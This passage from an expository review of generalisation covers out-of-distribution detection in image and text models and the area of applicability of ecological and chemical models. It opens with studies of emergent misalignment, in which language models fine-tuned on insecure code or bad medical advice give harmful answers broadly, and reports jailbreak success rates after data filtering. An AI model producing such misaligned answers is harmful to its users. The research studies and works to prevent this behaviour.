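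In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025) proposed the simpler explanation that fine-tuning rewards malicious behaviour in one area while nothing in the data rewards good behaviour elsewhere. This fits the finding that later training on good answers suppresses the effect, but doesn't by itself explain why bad behaviour spreads.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the spread of misalignment depends on similarity to the training data. They measured the distance between each of 822 test prompts and the average training prompt as one minus the cosine similarity of their representations in the original model. After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to prompts closer to the training data. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean that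 harmfulness always fell as distance increased.

The results are also evidence against a single "evil persona" that any bad data will activate. Changing the format of the training data but not its content, for example from medical advice to computer code, reduced misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average. In one model trained on bad medical advice, removing the direction associated with that model's own misalignment cut the rate of misaligned answers from 4.48 to 1.30 per cent. Removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code instead raised the rate to 15.28 per cent.

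Some of these explanations are compatible. For example, a model could have a pre-existing representation of reckless speakers that fine-tuning activates more strongly for some prompts than for others. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that supporters of each explanation have used different models, data and training methods, so existing results can't show which explanations are correct.

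### Examples in the prompt and examples in training

A language model can also learn from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. The model processes the examples together with the new question, and they affect its output only while they are in the prompt. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it affects every later prompt. The tangent kernel describes how a model generalises from fine-tuning, but not how it generalises from examples in a prompt.

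Li and colleagues fine-tuned four models on insecure code. For comparison, they gave the original models either eight examples of evil answers to general questions or simply an instruction to be evil. The harmfulness scores in the table run from 0 to 100.

| Source of the behaviour | Average harmfulness | Correlation with distance from the insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | 27.68 | −0.745 |
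| Eight examples in the prompt | 17.46 | +0.429 |
| Instruction to be evil | 49.94 | −0.082 |

Only fine-tuning produced behaviour that consistently faded with distance from the insecure code. Li and colleagues take this to show that fine-tuning differs from adopting a general persona. The comparison is flawed, however, because the examples in the prompt were not insecure code, so there is little reason to expect their effect to fade with distance from it. A better test would use the same examples for fine-tuning and in the prompt.

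Schreiber and Goldstein report that Nikita Afonin and colleagues put narrow harmful examples in the prompt and then asked other questions. The answers were misaligned 2 to 17 per cent of the time with medical and security examples, but never with insecure code. Training on insecure code can therefore have a broad effect that putting it in the prompt did not have, although differences between the models may account for part of this.

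### Forecasting behaviour on new inputs

Explaining a surprising answer after the fact is easier than predicting it. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, tested whether gradients connect insecure code to the harmful answers a model gives after training on it. They took 6,000 insecure examples and 6,000 matching secure ones, and scored each by how similar its gradient was to those of the harmful answers. In a Mistral model that had already learned from the insecure code, the score ranked insecure examples above secure ones with an AUROC of 0.865. In a Qwen model, the AUROC was 0.604.

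In the same models before fine-tuning, the figures were 0.431 and 0.552, close to chance. The link became clear only after fine-tuning, so measuring it beforehand would have given little warning. That measurement would also have required the harmful answers, which came from the fine-tuned models.

Nadaf had more success with a related measurement at the start of training. For each test prompt, he calculated how much the first training step should shift the model's preference towards a misaligned answer. This correlated with the actual shift over the next 375 steps at 0.77 to 0.80. But it mostly identified prompts on which the model's preferences are easy to shift with any data. The prediction worked equally well for the educational code, and a step on harmless chat pointed towards misaligned answers slightly more than a step on insecure code did. The measurement can help show where a model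 will change, but not whether the training data are dangerous.

The distance measure of Li and colleagues also uses only the original model, which makes it a better candidate for a forecast. The correlation of −0.73 would be weaker in practice, because they averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the variation between individual prompts, and reported the layer that gave the best result, though many other layers showed the same trend. The measure also failed when they paraphrased a question or added random tokens to the end. These changes sometimes altered the harmfulness of the answers considerably, but the correlation between harmfulness and distance was only between −0.23 and +0.07.

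A more flexible predictor did better on these altered prompts, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.75, but Li and colleagues had to fit it to the fine-tuned model's scores on other prompts. Zhang and colleagues also fitted their predictor to scores from the fine-tuned model. It used the original model's internal activity to predict 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in alignment scores between questions. Developers can use methods like these to extend a set of test results to untested questions, but not to predict the effects of training in advance.

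The most practical success is in choosing training data. Reddy and colleagues used a small model to compare 939,343 ordinary fine-tuning examples with known unsafe answers, and removed the fifth whose gradients were most similar. They then trained three other models on the rest. A standard jailbreak attack succeeded 37 per cent of the time on one of them, against 47.7 per cent after training on all the data. When a language model chose which examples to remove by reading them, the figure was 47.3 per cent. The other two models improved by 7 or 8 percentage points. The comparison made in the small model thus correctly predicted an effect in new models, though only an average effect. In one model, the benefit disappeared when they removed 40 per cent of the data.

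Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that an explanation of a model's inner workings should be falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict new behaviour. They judge that none of four common families of methods meets all three standards. One difficulty is that an explanation is itself a generalisation from a limited set of inputs. They cite researchers who used chat transcripts to identify an internal feature for refusing requests, then found that it did not carry over to ordinary web text.

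Their example of a translation model shows why this happens. Suppose that in the training sentences every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and that researchers find a neuron that makes the model use the Spanish masculine "el". The neuron may respond to doctors or to men, and both explanations fit every training sentence, just as "green" and "grue" fit every emerald examined so far. The two explanations give different predictions for a woman who is a doctor, so researchers need to test sentences about female doctors before they can use either explanation to predict the model's behaviour.

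## Scoring how unfamiliar an input is

Nobody can test a model in advance on every case it will meet, so many researchers have looked for ways to score how unfamiliar each input is at the time of use. Users could then set a threshold and not rely on the model for inputs that score above it. Most of this research concerns image classifiers, and most of it counts an input as out-of-distribution (OOD) if it shows none of the classifier's categories.

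### Five common scores

A classifier's last layer gives one number, called a logit, for each category. The softmax function turns the logits z_c into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_c=\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

The simplest score is one minus the highest of these probabilities. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed it in 2016 under the name maximum softmax probability, and it is still the usual baseline:

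$$U_{\text{softmax}}=1-\max_c p_c.$$

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 10 and 8 give the same probabilities as logits of 2 and 0. The energy score also takes account of their overall size:

$$U_{\text{energy}}=-\log\sum_c e^{z_c}.$$

This is −10.13 for the first pair and −2.13 for the second, so the second input counts as less familiar.

Two other scores use the network's representation h(x), normally taken from the layer before the logits. For the Mahalanobis score, we calculate the average representation μ_c of each category's training cases and a matrix Σ that records how the features vary together within categories. The score is the squared distance to the nearest average, adjusted for that variation:

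$$U_{\text{Mahalanobis}}=\min_c\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h(x)-\mu_c).$$

If the features vary independently, this means measuring each difference in standard deviations, squaring it and adding up the results. The nearest-neighbour score is the distance to the k-th closest training case,

$$U_{\text{neighbour}}=\lVert h(x)-h_{(k)}\rVert .$$

It makes no assumption about the shape of each category's cluster, but somebody has to store the training representations.

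The fifth score uses a density model, which is trained on unlabelled inputs and assigns each input a probability density p(x), also called its likelihood. The score is −log p(x), so inputs with a lower density count as more unfamiliar.

### A dog and an airplane

These scores can rank the same two inputs in opposite orders. Suppose a network encodes each photograph as two numbers, (h₁, h₂). The training photographs of dogs cluster around (2, 0) and those of cats around (−2, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction and no correlation. The logits are 2h₁ for "dog" and −2h₁ for "cat", which is the best possible classifier for these clusters if cats and dogs are equally common. The network receives a photograph of a rather cat-like dog, encoded as (0.1, 0), and one of an airplane, encoded as (2, 6).

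The dog's logits are 0.2 and −0.2, which give "dog" a probability of 0.60. Its squared distance from the average dog is 1.9², or 3.61. The airplane's logits are 4 and −4, which give "dog" a probability of 0.9997, but its squared distance from the average dog is 36.

| Input | Softmax score | Energy score | Mahalanobis score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat-like dog | 0.40 | −0.71 | 3.61 |
| Airplane | 0.0003 | −4.00 | 36 |

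The softmax and energy scores rate the dog as less familiar than the airplane. The Mahalanobis score does the opposite, which is clearly the better answer here. About one dog in six lies farther from the average than this one, while fewer than one dog in 60 million lies as far out as the airplane.

The Mahalanobis score works only because the network computes the second number. That number doesn't help distinguish cats from dogs, so training doesn't reward computing it. Without it, the airplane would lie exactly at the centre of the dogs, and no score based on the representation could detect that the airplane is unfamiliar.

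### Choosing a threshold

Researchers usually set the threshold so that 95 per cent of in-distribution (ID) test inputs pass. The false positive rate at 95 per cent, or FPR95, is the share of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs that also pass, where "positive" means accepted as familiar. Lower is better. A score that can't distinguish ID from OOD inputs would have an FPR95 of 95 per cent, because it would accept both equally often.

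AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, so it can be high even when the error rate at the chosen threshold is also high. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *ICONIC-444*, recommend a threshold that 99 per cent of ID inputs pass, rather than 95 per cent. They photographed food and other small objects on an industrial sorting machine, and rejecting 5 per cent of good produce is usually unacceptable in industrial sorting.

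Even a low FPR95 can mean many false alarms. Suppose 1 item in 100 on a conveyor belt is foreign and the detector's FPR95 is 20 per cent. Out of 10,000 items, it stops 80 of the 100 foreign ones but also 495 of the 9,900 good ones, so about 86 per cent of its alarms are false.

### What the scores measure instead

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that a classifier trained only on its own categories is unsuited to detecting inputs from a different distribution. Scores based on its outputs measure how unsure it is about which category to choose, while those based on its representation measure how far the input's features lie from those of the training cases. Neither is the same as measuring whether the input comes from a different distribution, and they argue that no adjustment to the formulas can fix this.

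Their simplest evidence about the representation comes from a ResNet18 trained on airplanes, cats and trucks until it was 95 per cent accurate. When they showed it dogs, the dogs' representations almost coincided with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the training categories with an AUROC of only 0.537. A network can tell cats from airplanes and trucks using features that dogs share, such as fur, so it need not learn the features that distinguish dogs from cats.

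Networks trained on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet learn many more features, but the problem remains. For four such networks, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the representations of both ID and OOD images, giving it information that ordinary detectors lack. Even this classifier could not fully separate the harder OOD sets. They call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses these features. That claim is a little too strong, because a curved boundary might separate images that a linear classifier can't.

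Further errors occur when the features that distinguish OOD images are obscured by features that don't. To measure this effect, Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, to ID and OOD images together. They kept between 32 and 256 directions, whichever number worked best, and the Mahalanobis score's AUROC rose by over 10 percentage points on average. However, the 32 directions that helped with one OOD set made detection worse on two others. This is the old problem of weighting features, since the right weights depend on which unfamiliar inputs will arrive, and users don't know that in advance.

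Output-based scores fail in two ways. The classifier can be unsure about familiar images, such as ImageNet photographs that show objects from several categories. When those were the only familiar images in the test, the AUROC for separating them from the ImageNet-OOD set was about 0.6. The classifier can also be confident about unfamiliar images. A small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks with as much confidence as it classified real trucks. For networks trained on ImageNet, none of the output-based scores could distinguish photographs of striped textures from familiar images.

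Such failures are common. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks on three OOD sets, and the softmax score had an average FPR95 of 66.5 per cent. The energy score and two similar scores also averaged over 60 per cent. Li and colleagues found the same problem in language, using a BART model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model was 96 per cent accurate on the kind of text it was trained on, but at the 95 per cent threshold, 95 to 96 per cent of sentence pairs from image captions passed as familiar, as did 83 to 88 per cent of pairs made from questions and Wikipedia text.

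This is strong evidence that the scores give no guarantee, and that users can't tell beforehand which inputs will get past them. But the scores still carry information, since accepting 60 per cent of OOD images is much better than accepting 95 per cent. Some of the failures may also be harmless. A classifier may well be wrong about a photograph with several objects, so a warning could be useful even though the image is familiar. The caption pairs have a correct answer among BART's three, so it isn't obvious that users should want to reject them. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) notes that tests of this kind do not depend on the monitored network, although users want to catch that network's errors.

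Engineers build image networks to give the same answer when an object moves or the picture is noisy. Li and colleagues argue that a network that does this well will give little sign of covariate shift in its outputs. Developers therefore have to decide whether a model should cope with a new hospital's slides or flag them.

### The correct density model is not the best detector

A density model seems better suited to the task, because it learns the distribution of the inputs directly. But whether an input is OOD depends on two distributions. By Bayes' rule,

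$$\frac{p(\text{OOD}\mid x)}{p(\text{ID}\mid x)}=\frac{p(x\mid \text{OOD})}{p(x\mid \text{ID})}\cdot\frac{p(\text{OOD})}{p(\text{ID})},$$

and the density model supplies only p(x | ID). An input can be rare among the training cases and rarer still everywhere else.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with inputs that are single numbers. The ID inputs follow N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the OOD inputs follow N(2, 1). The ratio p(x | OOD)/p(x | ID) is e^(2x−2), which rises steadily with x, so the best possible detector ranks inputs by x. The correct density model ranks them by distance from 0, so it scores −2 and 2 as equally unfamiliar.

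We can work out how much this costs. Let X be a random ID input and Y a random OOD input. Ranking by x is right when Y − X is positive. This difference has mean 2 and variance 2, so the AUROC is Φ(√2), or 0.921, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The correct density model is right when |Y| > |X|, which happens when Y − X and Y + X have the same sign. They are independent and have the same distribution, so the AUROC is

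$$0.921^2+0.079^2\approx 0.855.$$

A badly wrong model, N(μ, 1) with μ far below zero, detects unfamiliar inputs better than the correct model does. Its density falls as x rises over the range where the inputs lie, so it ranks them by x. As μ goes to minus infinity, it becomes the best possible detector, even though its fit to the training data becomes as bad as possible.

The example depends on knowing where the OOD inputs are. If they followed N(−2, 1) instead, the wrong model's AUROC would be 0.079, while the correct model's would still be 0.855. The correct model therefore seems a safer choice for someone who doesn't know what inputs to expect. The example still shows that improving a density model does not necessarily improve detection.

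Density also depends on how we describe the inputs. Suppose the sides of some square tiles are spread evenly between 1 and 2 cm. Every tile has the same density when described by side length, but when described by area, the smallest tile has twice the density of the largest. A detector using area would therefore count large tiles as less familiar, though only the description has changed. The ratio of two densities does not depend on the description. A score based on p(x) alone does, because it in effect compares the training data with inputs spread evenly over the whole space, and what counts as "evenly" depends on the description.

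The level of detail a model captures matters too. Li and colleagues imagine training images with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that captures the frequency of each breed would typically rate a dog as 100 times less likely than a cat, which does not help someone detect other animals.

In 2018 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues, among others, found that deep generative models can give out-of-distribution images higher likelihood than in-distribution ones. In the best-known case, models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers than to photographs like those they were trained on. Later work attributed such failures partly to models learning how neighbouring pixels go together rather than what the picture shows.

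In high dimensions, a very strange input can have a higher likelihood than any training case. If an input consists of d independent numbers, each drawn from N(0, 1), the density is highest where they are all 0. An input of all zeros would still be very strange, because almost every input drawn from this distribution lies at a distance of about √d from that point, or 100 if d is 10,000.

One response is to measure typicality, for example by checking whether an input's distance from zero is close to √d. Li and colleagues object that the choice of distance is arbitrary. If we instead check the average of the d numbers, which should be close to 0, an input of all zeros looks perfectly typical.

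Their experiments on real images support this. They fitted one cluster per category to a network's ImageNet representations, then deliberately made the fit worse by replacing the measured covariances with a trivial one, and detection steadily improved. They also tested a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, trained on ImageNet. It detected unfamiliar photographs of plants and animals reasonably well but failed badly on textures, which it could often reconstruct accurately from noisy versions despite never having trained on them.

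### Proposed remedies and what they cost

Outlier exposure adds a second set of images to training and teaches the network to be unsure about them. The training loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}=\text{average loss on the training cases}+\alpha\times\text{average loss on the outliers},$$

where the target for every outlier is an equal probability for each category, and α sets how much the outliers count. Li and colleagues tried this with a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. It improved detection on most sets of new categories, though not on handwritten digits, which look little like the outliers. Accuracy on the network's own test images fell, and accuracy under covariate shift fell by over 10 per cent. The network had learned to be unsure about a wide range of images, including some that it would otherwise have classified correctly.

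Another remedy is to train an ensemble of several networks and measure how much they disagree. Two networks give "cat" an average probability of 0.5 both when each gives it 0.5 and when one is certain of "cat" and the other of "dog", but they disagree only in the second case. Researchers call the uncertainty behind such disagreement epistemic, because it comes from not knowing which model is right. Many expect it to grow as inputs get further from the training data.

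An ensemble requires several training runs instead of one. Li and colleagues raise the more fundamental objection that, with enough training data, the models all agree, so their disagreement can no longer identify OOD inputs. They confirmed this with a Bayesian version of a network's last layer, which became worse at detection as they added ID data. But the data in that experiment were enough to determine the layer's weights, which may not be true in a large network. The eye-disease networks described earlier agreed on ordinary images but varied on those from a new camera, and an ensemble can use that kind of disagreement to detect unfamiliar inputs.

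A third remedy is to give the classifier an extra category for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra category. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra category, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to the training categories. Developers using this method have to collect examples similar to the OOD inputs that will turn up later, and in a task such as driving, those inputs differ every time.

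Combining an output-based score with a representation-based one takes little extra computation, but it helped only with some networks and some OOD sets. Larger networks with broader pretraining help more reliably, since they learn features they don't need for telling their own categories apart. On ImageNet-OOD, the energy score's FPR95 was 84.5 per cent for ResNet18 and 46.9 per cent for the largest network tested, a version of DINOv2 pretrained on internet images. Progress is slow, though, and even with this network the oracle fell more than 5 percentage points short of perfect separation. Training a network of that size is expensive, and the more images it has seen, the harder it is to say what would be new to it.

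### Where detection works

Detection can be nearly perfect when new inputs are very different from the training cases. Krumpl and colleagues tested 22 scores on classifiers of almonds, wheat, kernels and foods in general. Their "near" OOD inputs were other foods, "far" ones were non-food objects such as stones and glass, "extreme" ones were ordinary photographs from other collections, and "synthetic" ones imitated faults such as a broken camera. The table shows the percentage of OOD images accepted with the softmax score and with GRAM, the best score overall. GRAM uses the correlations between a network's internal features at several layers.

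| OOD inputs | Softmax, 95% threshold | GRAM, 95% threshold | GRAM, 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 68.8 | 35.7 | 54.6 |
| Far | 60.7 | 19.8 | 36.9 |
| Extreme | 57.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Synthetic | 62.4 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

The choice of score can matter a great deal, and earlier layers can supply much of the information lost in the outputs. But scores that do well on average can still fail in strange ways. On one network trained to sort almonds, GRAM accepted 90.6 per cent of wood pellets and 57.6 per cent of cigarette butts at the 95 per cent threshold. The ranking of scores may also differ on other data. Krumpl and colleagues think feature-based scores do well here because every object appears alone against the same blue background.

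In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) compared 15 OOD sets using EVA02-L, a large network with broad pretraining. They chose the best of 21 scores for each set and got an FPR95 of 1.2 per cent on plant photographs, 16.9 per cent on the carefully checked NINCO set, and 48.2 per cent on the hardest earlier set. Real users would do somewhat worse because they can't choose the score after seeing the results.

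Their own set was harder still, with an FPR95 of 65.0 per cent. It consists of 655 mislabelled images from ImageNet's validation set that show nothing from ImageNet's 1,000 categories. One shows a fish, a Denison barb, labelled "electric ray". More than half show a close relative of the category on the label. Since people had already mistaken these images for known categories, the result is best read as a measure of how detectors do on unusually hard cases.

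Some newer scores modify the Mahalanobis distance. The relative version subtracts the distance to the training data as a whole, so that features on which all the categories vary count for less. Mahalanobis++ rescales every representation to length 1 before computing the distance. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, Mahalanobis++ or its relative version gave the lowest FPR95 for six of the eight classifiers, but only by a small margin.

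Vision-language models allow a different approach, because they represent images and written labels in the same space. The NegLabel method compares an image with the names of the known categories and also with a list of "negative" labels for other things. The familiarity score is the share of the total similarity that goes to the known names:

$$s(x)=\frac{\sum_{\text{known}} e^{\cos(x,\,t)/\tau}}{\sum_{\text{known}} e^{\cos(x,\,t)/\tau}+\sum_{\text{negative}} e^{\cos(x,\,t)/\tau}}.$$

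Here t is the representation of a label and τ is 0.01, so small differences in cosine change the score a lot. Suppose an image has a cosine of 0.30 with "electric ray" and 0.33 with "Denison barb", and all other labels are much less similar. The second term is then e³ (about 20) times the first, so the image's familiarity is about 0.05. Without "Denison barb" on the list, its familiarity would be close to 1.

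Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight vision-language models on their dataset. Without negative labels, the best scores gave an average FPR95 of 77.8 per cent. Negative labels from a general dictionary reduced this to 74.6 per cent, and close relatives of each known category, suggested by a language model, reduced it to 58.6 per cent. When the negative labels included the correct names of the OOD objects, it was 13.8 per cent. The models' representations therefore contained most of the information needed, but the detectors lacked a list of the right alternatives. Li and colleagues' experiment with feature directions supports this conclusion. There are also theorems on when a detector can learn to recognise OOD inputs from ID data alone.

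### Faults in the benchmarks

Some published results are hard to interpret because the test sets were faulty. In *In or Out?*, Julian Bitterwolf and colleagues (2023) examined the sets commonly used with ImageNet and found that in some, more than half of the images contained objects from ImageNet's own categories. If half of an OOD set is familiar, even a perfect detector will have an FPR95 of about 48 per cent, because it correctly accepts 95 per cent of that half. Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement, NINCO, and checked every image in it.

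As examples of these errors, Krumpl and colleagues mention a category of hayfields in an OOD set, although ImageNet has a category for hay, and pictures of the sky that contain airplanes. They also point out that the images in ImageNet-OOD come from ImageNet-21k, a larger collection that developers often use for pretraining. Li and colleagues found that AUROC on ImageNet-OOD jumped for networks with this pretraining, even though their accuracy on ImageNet barely differed. The jump probably occurred because the networks had already seen the supposedly new categories during pretraining.

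A test can also make a good detector look bad if the inputs it labels unfamiliar come from a category the model trained on. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, got an AUROC of 0.326, well below chance, for a detector of unfamiliar documents when those documents were memos and the model had trained on memos. After Balachandran removed memos from training, the AUROC was 0.911. A check designed to recognise this mistake flagged only one of 24 standard pairs of in-distribution and out-of-distribution datasets, and Balachandran thinks that pair is simply difficult. The mistake may therefore be rare in standard benchmarks, although the evidence comes from one independent researcher's preprint.

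Many detectors also have settings that developers tune on a sample of OOD data. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of sample can change which detector performs best. They propose leaving out some of the training categories, training the network on the rest, and tuning the detector to recognise the missing ones. This method needs no outside data, but it assumes that future OOD inputs will resemble the categories left out.

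### Why large language models are harder

The same methods apply, with some changes, to a text model with a known and narrow training set. The model represents each token in a text separately, and a common method averages these representations before computing the Mahalanobis score. Averaging can give familiar and unfamiliar texts the same score. For example, suppose familiar texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while unfamiliar texts have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds average to about (0, 0).

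In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) replaced the plain average over tokens with a weighted average whose weights are learned. They tested it on a network that summarises BBC news articles, using other news sources, Reddit posts and chat conversations as OOD inputs. The average FPR95 was 4.67 per cent, against 27.84 per cent for the best earlier method. The improvement was smaller on a translation task, from 77.08 to 70.37 per cent.

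They also tested perplexity, which is high when a model gives its own output a low probability. Its AUROC was 0.417 on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, so by this measure those articles looked slightly more familiar than BBC articles. An earlier study found that a summariser trained on BBC articles often responds to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted". A stock sentence like this is easy to predict, which may explain part of the result.

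The training distribution of a general-purpose language model is hard even to define. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes such models as pretrained on "massive and diverse datasets". When the training text includes recipes, court judgments, computer code and chat in many languages, almost any request resembles some of it. Hofmann and colleagues define an OOD text as one whose probability under the training distribution is below a threshold. But every long text has a tiny probability, because there are so many possible texts, and the model may still handle a rare text well.

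Developers often don't disclose the training data, so outsiders can't calculate the average and covariance for a Mahalanobis score or find the nearest training cases. They also can't confirm that a test text is new. Even if they could search the training data for exact matches, they would miss paraphrases and translations.

Training also usually has several stages, and an input can be ordinary in one and unusual in another. For example, pretraining text contains many programming questions, but the answers used to repair the GPT-4o model described earlier did not cover them well enough.

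People outside the company can still measure how far an input is from texts they have, such as the prompts they tested the model on or, as in the forecasts of emergent misalignment described earlier, their own fine-tuning data. That distance may be very different from the input's distance from everything the model has learned.

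## Drawing a limit around the cases a model may be used on

Ecologists and chemists often have to decide from an unfamiliarity score whether to apply a model to a new case. They train models on the few measured places or substances, set a limit on which cases a model may be used for, and either make no prediction for the others or arrange to measure them.

### The area of applicability

Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, define a model's area of applicability as the area where its cross-validation error holds on average. In cross-validation, developers split the training cases into groups called folds, train the model on all but one fold, and measure its errors on the one left out. They repeat this for every fold and combine the results.

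To find the area, Meyer and Pebesma proceed as follows:

1. Standardise each predictor (input feature) by subtracting its mean in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation, so that millimetres of rain and degrees of temperature become comparable.
2. Multiply each predictor by its importance to the trained model. One measure of importance is how much the model's error rises when someone shuffles that predictor's values among the cases.
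3. Find the distance from the new case to the nearest training case.
4. Divide it by the mean distance between training cases. The result is the dissimilarity index.
5. Calculate the same index for every training case, using its nearest neighbour in a different fold, and set the threshold near the top of these values.

If x_j is the standardised value of predictor j for the new case, x_ij its value for training case i, w_j its importance and d̄ the mean distance between training cases, the index is

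$$\mathrm{DI}(x)=\frac{1}{\bar d}\,\min_i\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2\,(x_j-x_{ij})^2}.$$

In one example, the new case is 2.46 from its nearest training case and the mean distance between training cases is 2.29, so the index is 2.46/2.29 = 1.07. The new case is therefore farther from every training case than training cases are from each other on average.

The last step uses different folds because the model predicted each training case when trained without that case's fold. The cross-validation error therefore measures the model's accuracy at the distances between cases in different folds, and is weak evidence of its accuracy on cases farther away.

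To choose a threshold, Meyer and Pebesma needed to know the true value at every location, so they calculated 81 artificial variables across Europe from real climate data. For each variable, they drew three random samples of sites at each of four sizes (25, 50, 75 and 100), which gave 81 × 4 × 3 = 972 tasks. They used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and measured its error as root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error.

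The best threshold was the 95th percentile of the training cases' values. With this threshold, the cross-validated error and the true error inside the area differed by only 0.002 on average, while errors outside were much larger. The two errors could still differ on any single map. The current software uses the highest training value after removing outliers, as Meyer (2026) explains in *Area of applicability of spatial prediction models*.

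One of the 972 tasks was to predict a variable between 0 and 1 from 50 sampled sites. The cross-validated error was 0.08, and the true error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside it. The correlation between the index and the size of the error was 0.71. Disagreement among the trees, a common measure of uncertainty, did not match the pattern of errors. Beyond the range of the training data, each tree repeats a value it learned near the edge, so the trees need not disagree more as cases get further from that range.

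The limit depends on how developers cross-validate. Meyer and Pebesma sampled ten points around each of 50 sites. When they assigned points to folds at random, most points had a near-identical neighbour in another fold. The cross-validated error was 0.021, but the area within the limit was small. When they left out whole clusters instead, the error rose to 0.039 and the area became much larger. The true errors inside the two areas were 0.024 and 0.043, each close to its cross-validated estimate. Reporting the error from random folds with the area from leaving out whole clusters would make the map look better than it is.

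The match is not always so close. In a clustered example in Meyer's tutorial, the cross-validated error was 2,495, while the true error was 3,309 inside the area and 10,855 outside it. Meyer describes the cross-validated error and the true error inside the area as in high agreement, although the true error was about a third higher. The limit still separated good predictions from very bad ones.

### Counting similar training cases

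The dissimilarity index uses only the nearest training case, so it doesn't distinguish a new case with one close neighbour from a new case with many. Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of local training data point densities*, count how many training cases lie within the threshold distance of the new case. They call this number the local point density, and a density of zero means the case is outside the area of applicability.

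They tested it on an artificial variable across Europe, with 100 sites sampled either at random or in ten clusters.

| Sampling | Cross-validated error | True error, whole map | True error inside the limit | Share of map inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.044 | 90.1% |
| Clustered | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.078 | 96.1% |

With random sampling, the error over the whole map was twice the cross-validated figure. The excess came from the tenth of the map outside the limit, where the error, inferred from these figures, was roughly 0.3. With clustered sampling, the cross-validated figure was about right for the whole map but too high inside the limit.

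Errors also varied within the limit, from above the cross-validated error where there were few similar training cases to well below it where there were many. Schumacher and colleagues used the cross-validation results to predict error from the density of similar training cases and, separately, from the dissimilarity index. Density accounted for 74 per cent of the variation in the true error with random sampling and 71 per cent with clustered sampling, compared with 57 and 40 per cent for the index.

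Both tests used the same artificial variable, which depended entirely on the climate data, so the advantage may be smaller in practice. When Schumacher and colleagues mapped plant species across South America from 703 sites, the western Amazon had a low dissimilarity index but few similar training cases. A user who checked only the index would have missed how little data supported that part of the map.

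### What the weighting assumes

The dissimilarity index takes its feature weights from the model. In the case study with 50 sites, removing the weights lowered the correlation between the index and the size of the error from 0.71 to 0.62. But the method assumes that the weights correctly reflect which features matter, including in places where the model has no data.

Meyer's tutorial contains an example of how this can fail. The variable to map is

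$$\text{bio2}\times\text{bio5}+\text{bio10}^2-\frac{\text{bio13}^2}{\text{bio14}^2\times\text{bio19}},$$

where the first three predictors describe temperature. The other three are rainfall in the wettest month, the driest month and the coldest quarter. The model, trained on 20 sites in central Europe, gave the last two predictors a weight of zero.

That is reasonable in central Europe. With 100 mm of rain in the wettest month, 40 mm in the driest and 150 mm in the coldest quarter, the fraction is 0.04, which is negligible beside values in the thousands. In a place with the same temperatures and wettest month, but 1 mm in the driest month and 3 mm in the coldest quarter, the fraction is about 3,333, which is more than the model's cross-validated error of 2,960. The dissimilarity index would be the same in both places, because the two predictors that differ have zero weight.

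A model that relies on a shortcut causes the same problem. For the classifier that learned to detect snow, the weighting would put a husky in snow close to the training wolves. Schumacher and colleagues acknowledge that their measure inherits such spurious features, and argue that dense training data is then even more important. In this example, however, more photographs of wolves in snow would raise the density around the husky without making the classifier any more accurate about it.

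Meyer and Pebesma list other choices that lack a firm justification. For instance, replacing a predictor with its logarithm leaves a random forest's predictions unchanged but can change the area of applicability considerably. They also suggest that experts could set the weights before training. This would let knowledge from outside the data correct the limit, if the experts know which features matter.

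### Similar molecules with different effects

Meyer and Pebesma took the idea of a limit partly from chemistry, where researchers call it the applicability domain. Toxicologists use models that predict a substance's effects from its structure. In 2004 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted principles for using these models in regulation. Under these principles, a model should have a defined applicability domain and, if possible, an explanation of the mechanism.

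Toxicologists also use read-across, in which they predict the effect of an untested substance from tests on one or a few similar substances. This method avoids some animal experiments but depends heavily on which substances they compare.

Chemists often measure similarity with fingerprints, which are lists of the structural features a molecule has. The Tanimoto coefficient of two fingerprints, A and B, is the number of features they share divided by the number found in either:

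$$T(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

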